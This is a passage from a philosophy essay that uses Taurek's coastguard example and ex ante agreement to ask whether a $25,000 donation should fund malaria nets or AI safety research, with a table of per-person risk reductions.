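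Walen also distinguishes between policy-makers affirming that individuals may make certain choices and policy-makers regulating a problem that emerges from many people's actions. When they only affirm a choice, such as driving to a pharmacy, they don't need to reassess its risk just because millions of people will make it. When they regulate such a problem, they should treat the regulation as their own act and assess it with whichever measure fits.

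The donor's choice involves a conflict, since the 7,500 want nets and almost everyone else would gain more from AI safety. Which measure applies depends on whether the 8.3 billion ought to waive their claims. If someone ought to drive half a mile to bring a stranger medicine that lowers the stranger's risk by 1 in 1,500, each of the 8.3 billion probably ought to waive their claim, and the donor should buy nets. If they need not waive their claims, the donor has to look at outcomes. That measure favours nets or AI safety depending on whether the donor discounts claims before or after judging their relevance.

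### What each person would agree to beforehand

One can also support the AI grant without adding up anyone's claims by drawing on John Taurek, a philosopher who opposed counting numbers altogether. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he says he would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving fifty.

Taurek then considers a coastguard captain whose ship is halfway between a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. Almost everybody thinks the captain must sail north. Taurek agrees that this may be his duty, but explains it by an agreement among the islanders, who paid for the ship together. None of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, so a policy of saving the larger number gave each of them the best chance of rescue. The captain can justify leaving the few behind by citing a policy that was in their own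 interest when they joined. Otsuka applied this idea to the New Yorkers and the Texans.

The same reasoning can be applied to AI safety. Spread over 8.3 billion people, $25,000 comes to about $0.000003 each, and in return each person's risk of death falls by one in a billion. That averts 8.3 expected deaths at about $3,000 each, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values their own risk reduction at more than $3,000 per expected death. At the rate Jones uses for a rich country, the reduction is worth a cent to each person, over 3,000 times its cost. Even for someone living on $2 a day, $3,000 is only about four years' income, which seems a low value to put on one's own life.

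In this argument, each person compares their own three millionths of a dollar with their own chance of survival. Nobody's gain is weighed against another person's loss, so even someone who rejects all aggregation can accept it. It is a good argument for a tax, even in a single rich country whose government counts only its own citizens.

The argument might also justify AI safety spending to a dying patient, which is otherwise hard to do by appeal to people's small claims to AI safety. Citizens who don't know which of them will fall ill would first want their government to pay for treatments like Donald's, since $25,000 spent that way lowers the average American's risk of death by about three in a billion. But they would choose AI safety over a treatment that costs $100,000 per life saved, since $25,000 spent on that treatment lowers the risk by less than one in a billion. People who already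 know they are likely to need the treatment don't have this reason to agree.

Taurek recognizes this limit. If most islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know that a policy of saving the larger number will usually leave them behind. They might demand to pay less for the ship or to receive some compensating benefit. He thinks it would be sophistry to tell them that morality requires them to accept the majority's terms.

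The people who could receive nets are in the same position as the southerners. The AI grant is worth more than $0.000003 to each of them, but the alternative is a chance of a net, not $0.000003 to keep. That chance is worth more to each of them than the AI grant, however highly they value their lives, even if the charity might send the nets to any of 500 million people.

| What a person knows | Risk reduction from the net grant | Risk reduction from the AI grant | Better for that person |
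|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about where they live | 0.6 in a billion | 1 in a billion | AI safety |
| They live outside the malarial regions | 0 | 1 in a billion | AI safety |
| They are one of 500 million possible recipients | 10 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Nets |
| They will receive a net | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in a billion | Nets |

Everyone would prefer the AI grant only if each person reasoned as if they could be anybody on Earth. People know roughly where they live, so this agreement is imaginary, and asking them to reason as if they didn't know comes close to adding up their claims indirectly. The AI grant would be better for every possible recipient of the nets only if the nets were equally likely to reach any of more than five billion people.

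A larger budget doesn't change this if effects add up. Spending $25 billion on AI safety work might lower everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000, which is more than a single net does. But the same money would buy about 15 rounds of nets for all 500 million people, lowering each person's risk by about 1 in 100.

The money also belongs to the donor rather than to the people affected. Taurek imagines islanders who send their rescue ship to a poorer island nearby, where people have paid nothing towards it and agreed to no policy for using it. He asks whether always going to the larger group could reflect equal concern for each of those people. The families hoping for nets are in much the same position. On this arithmetic, 8.3 billion people each have a reason to pay three ten-thousandths of a cent for AI safety, but the donor could still spend the $25,000 on nets.
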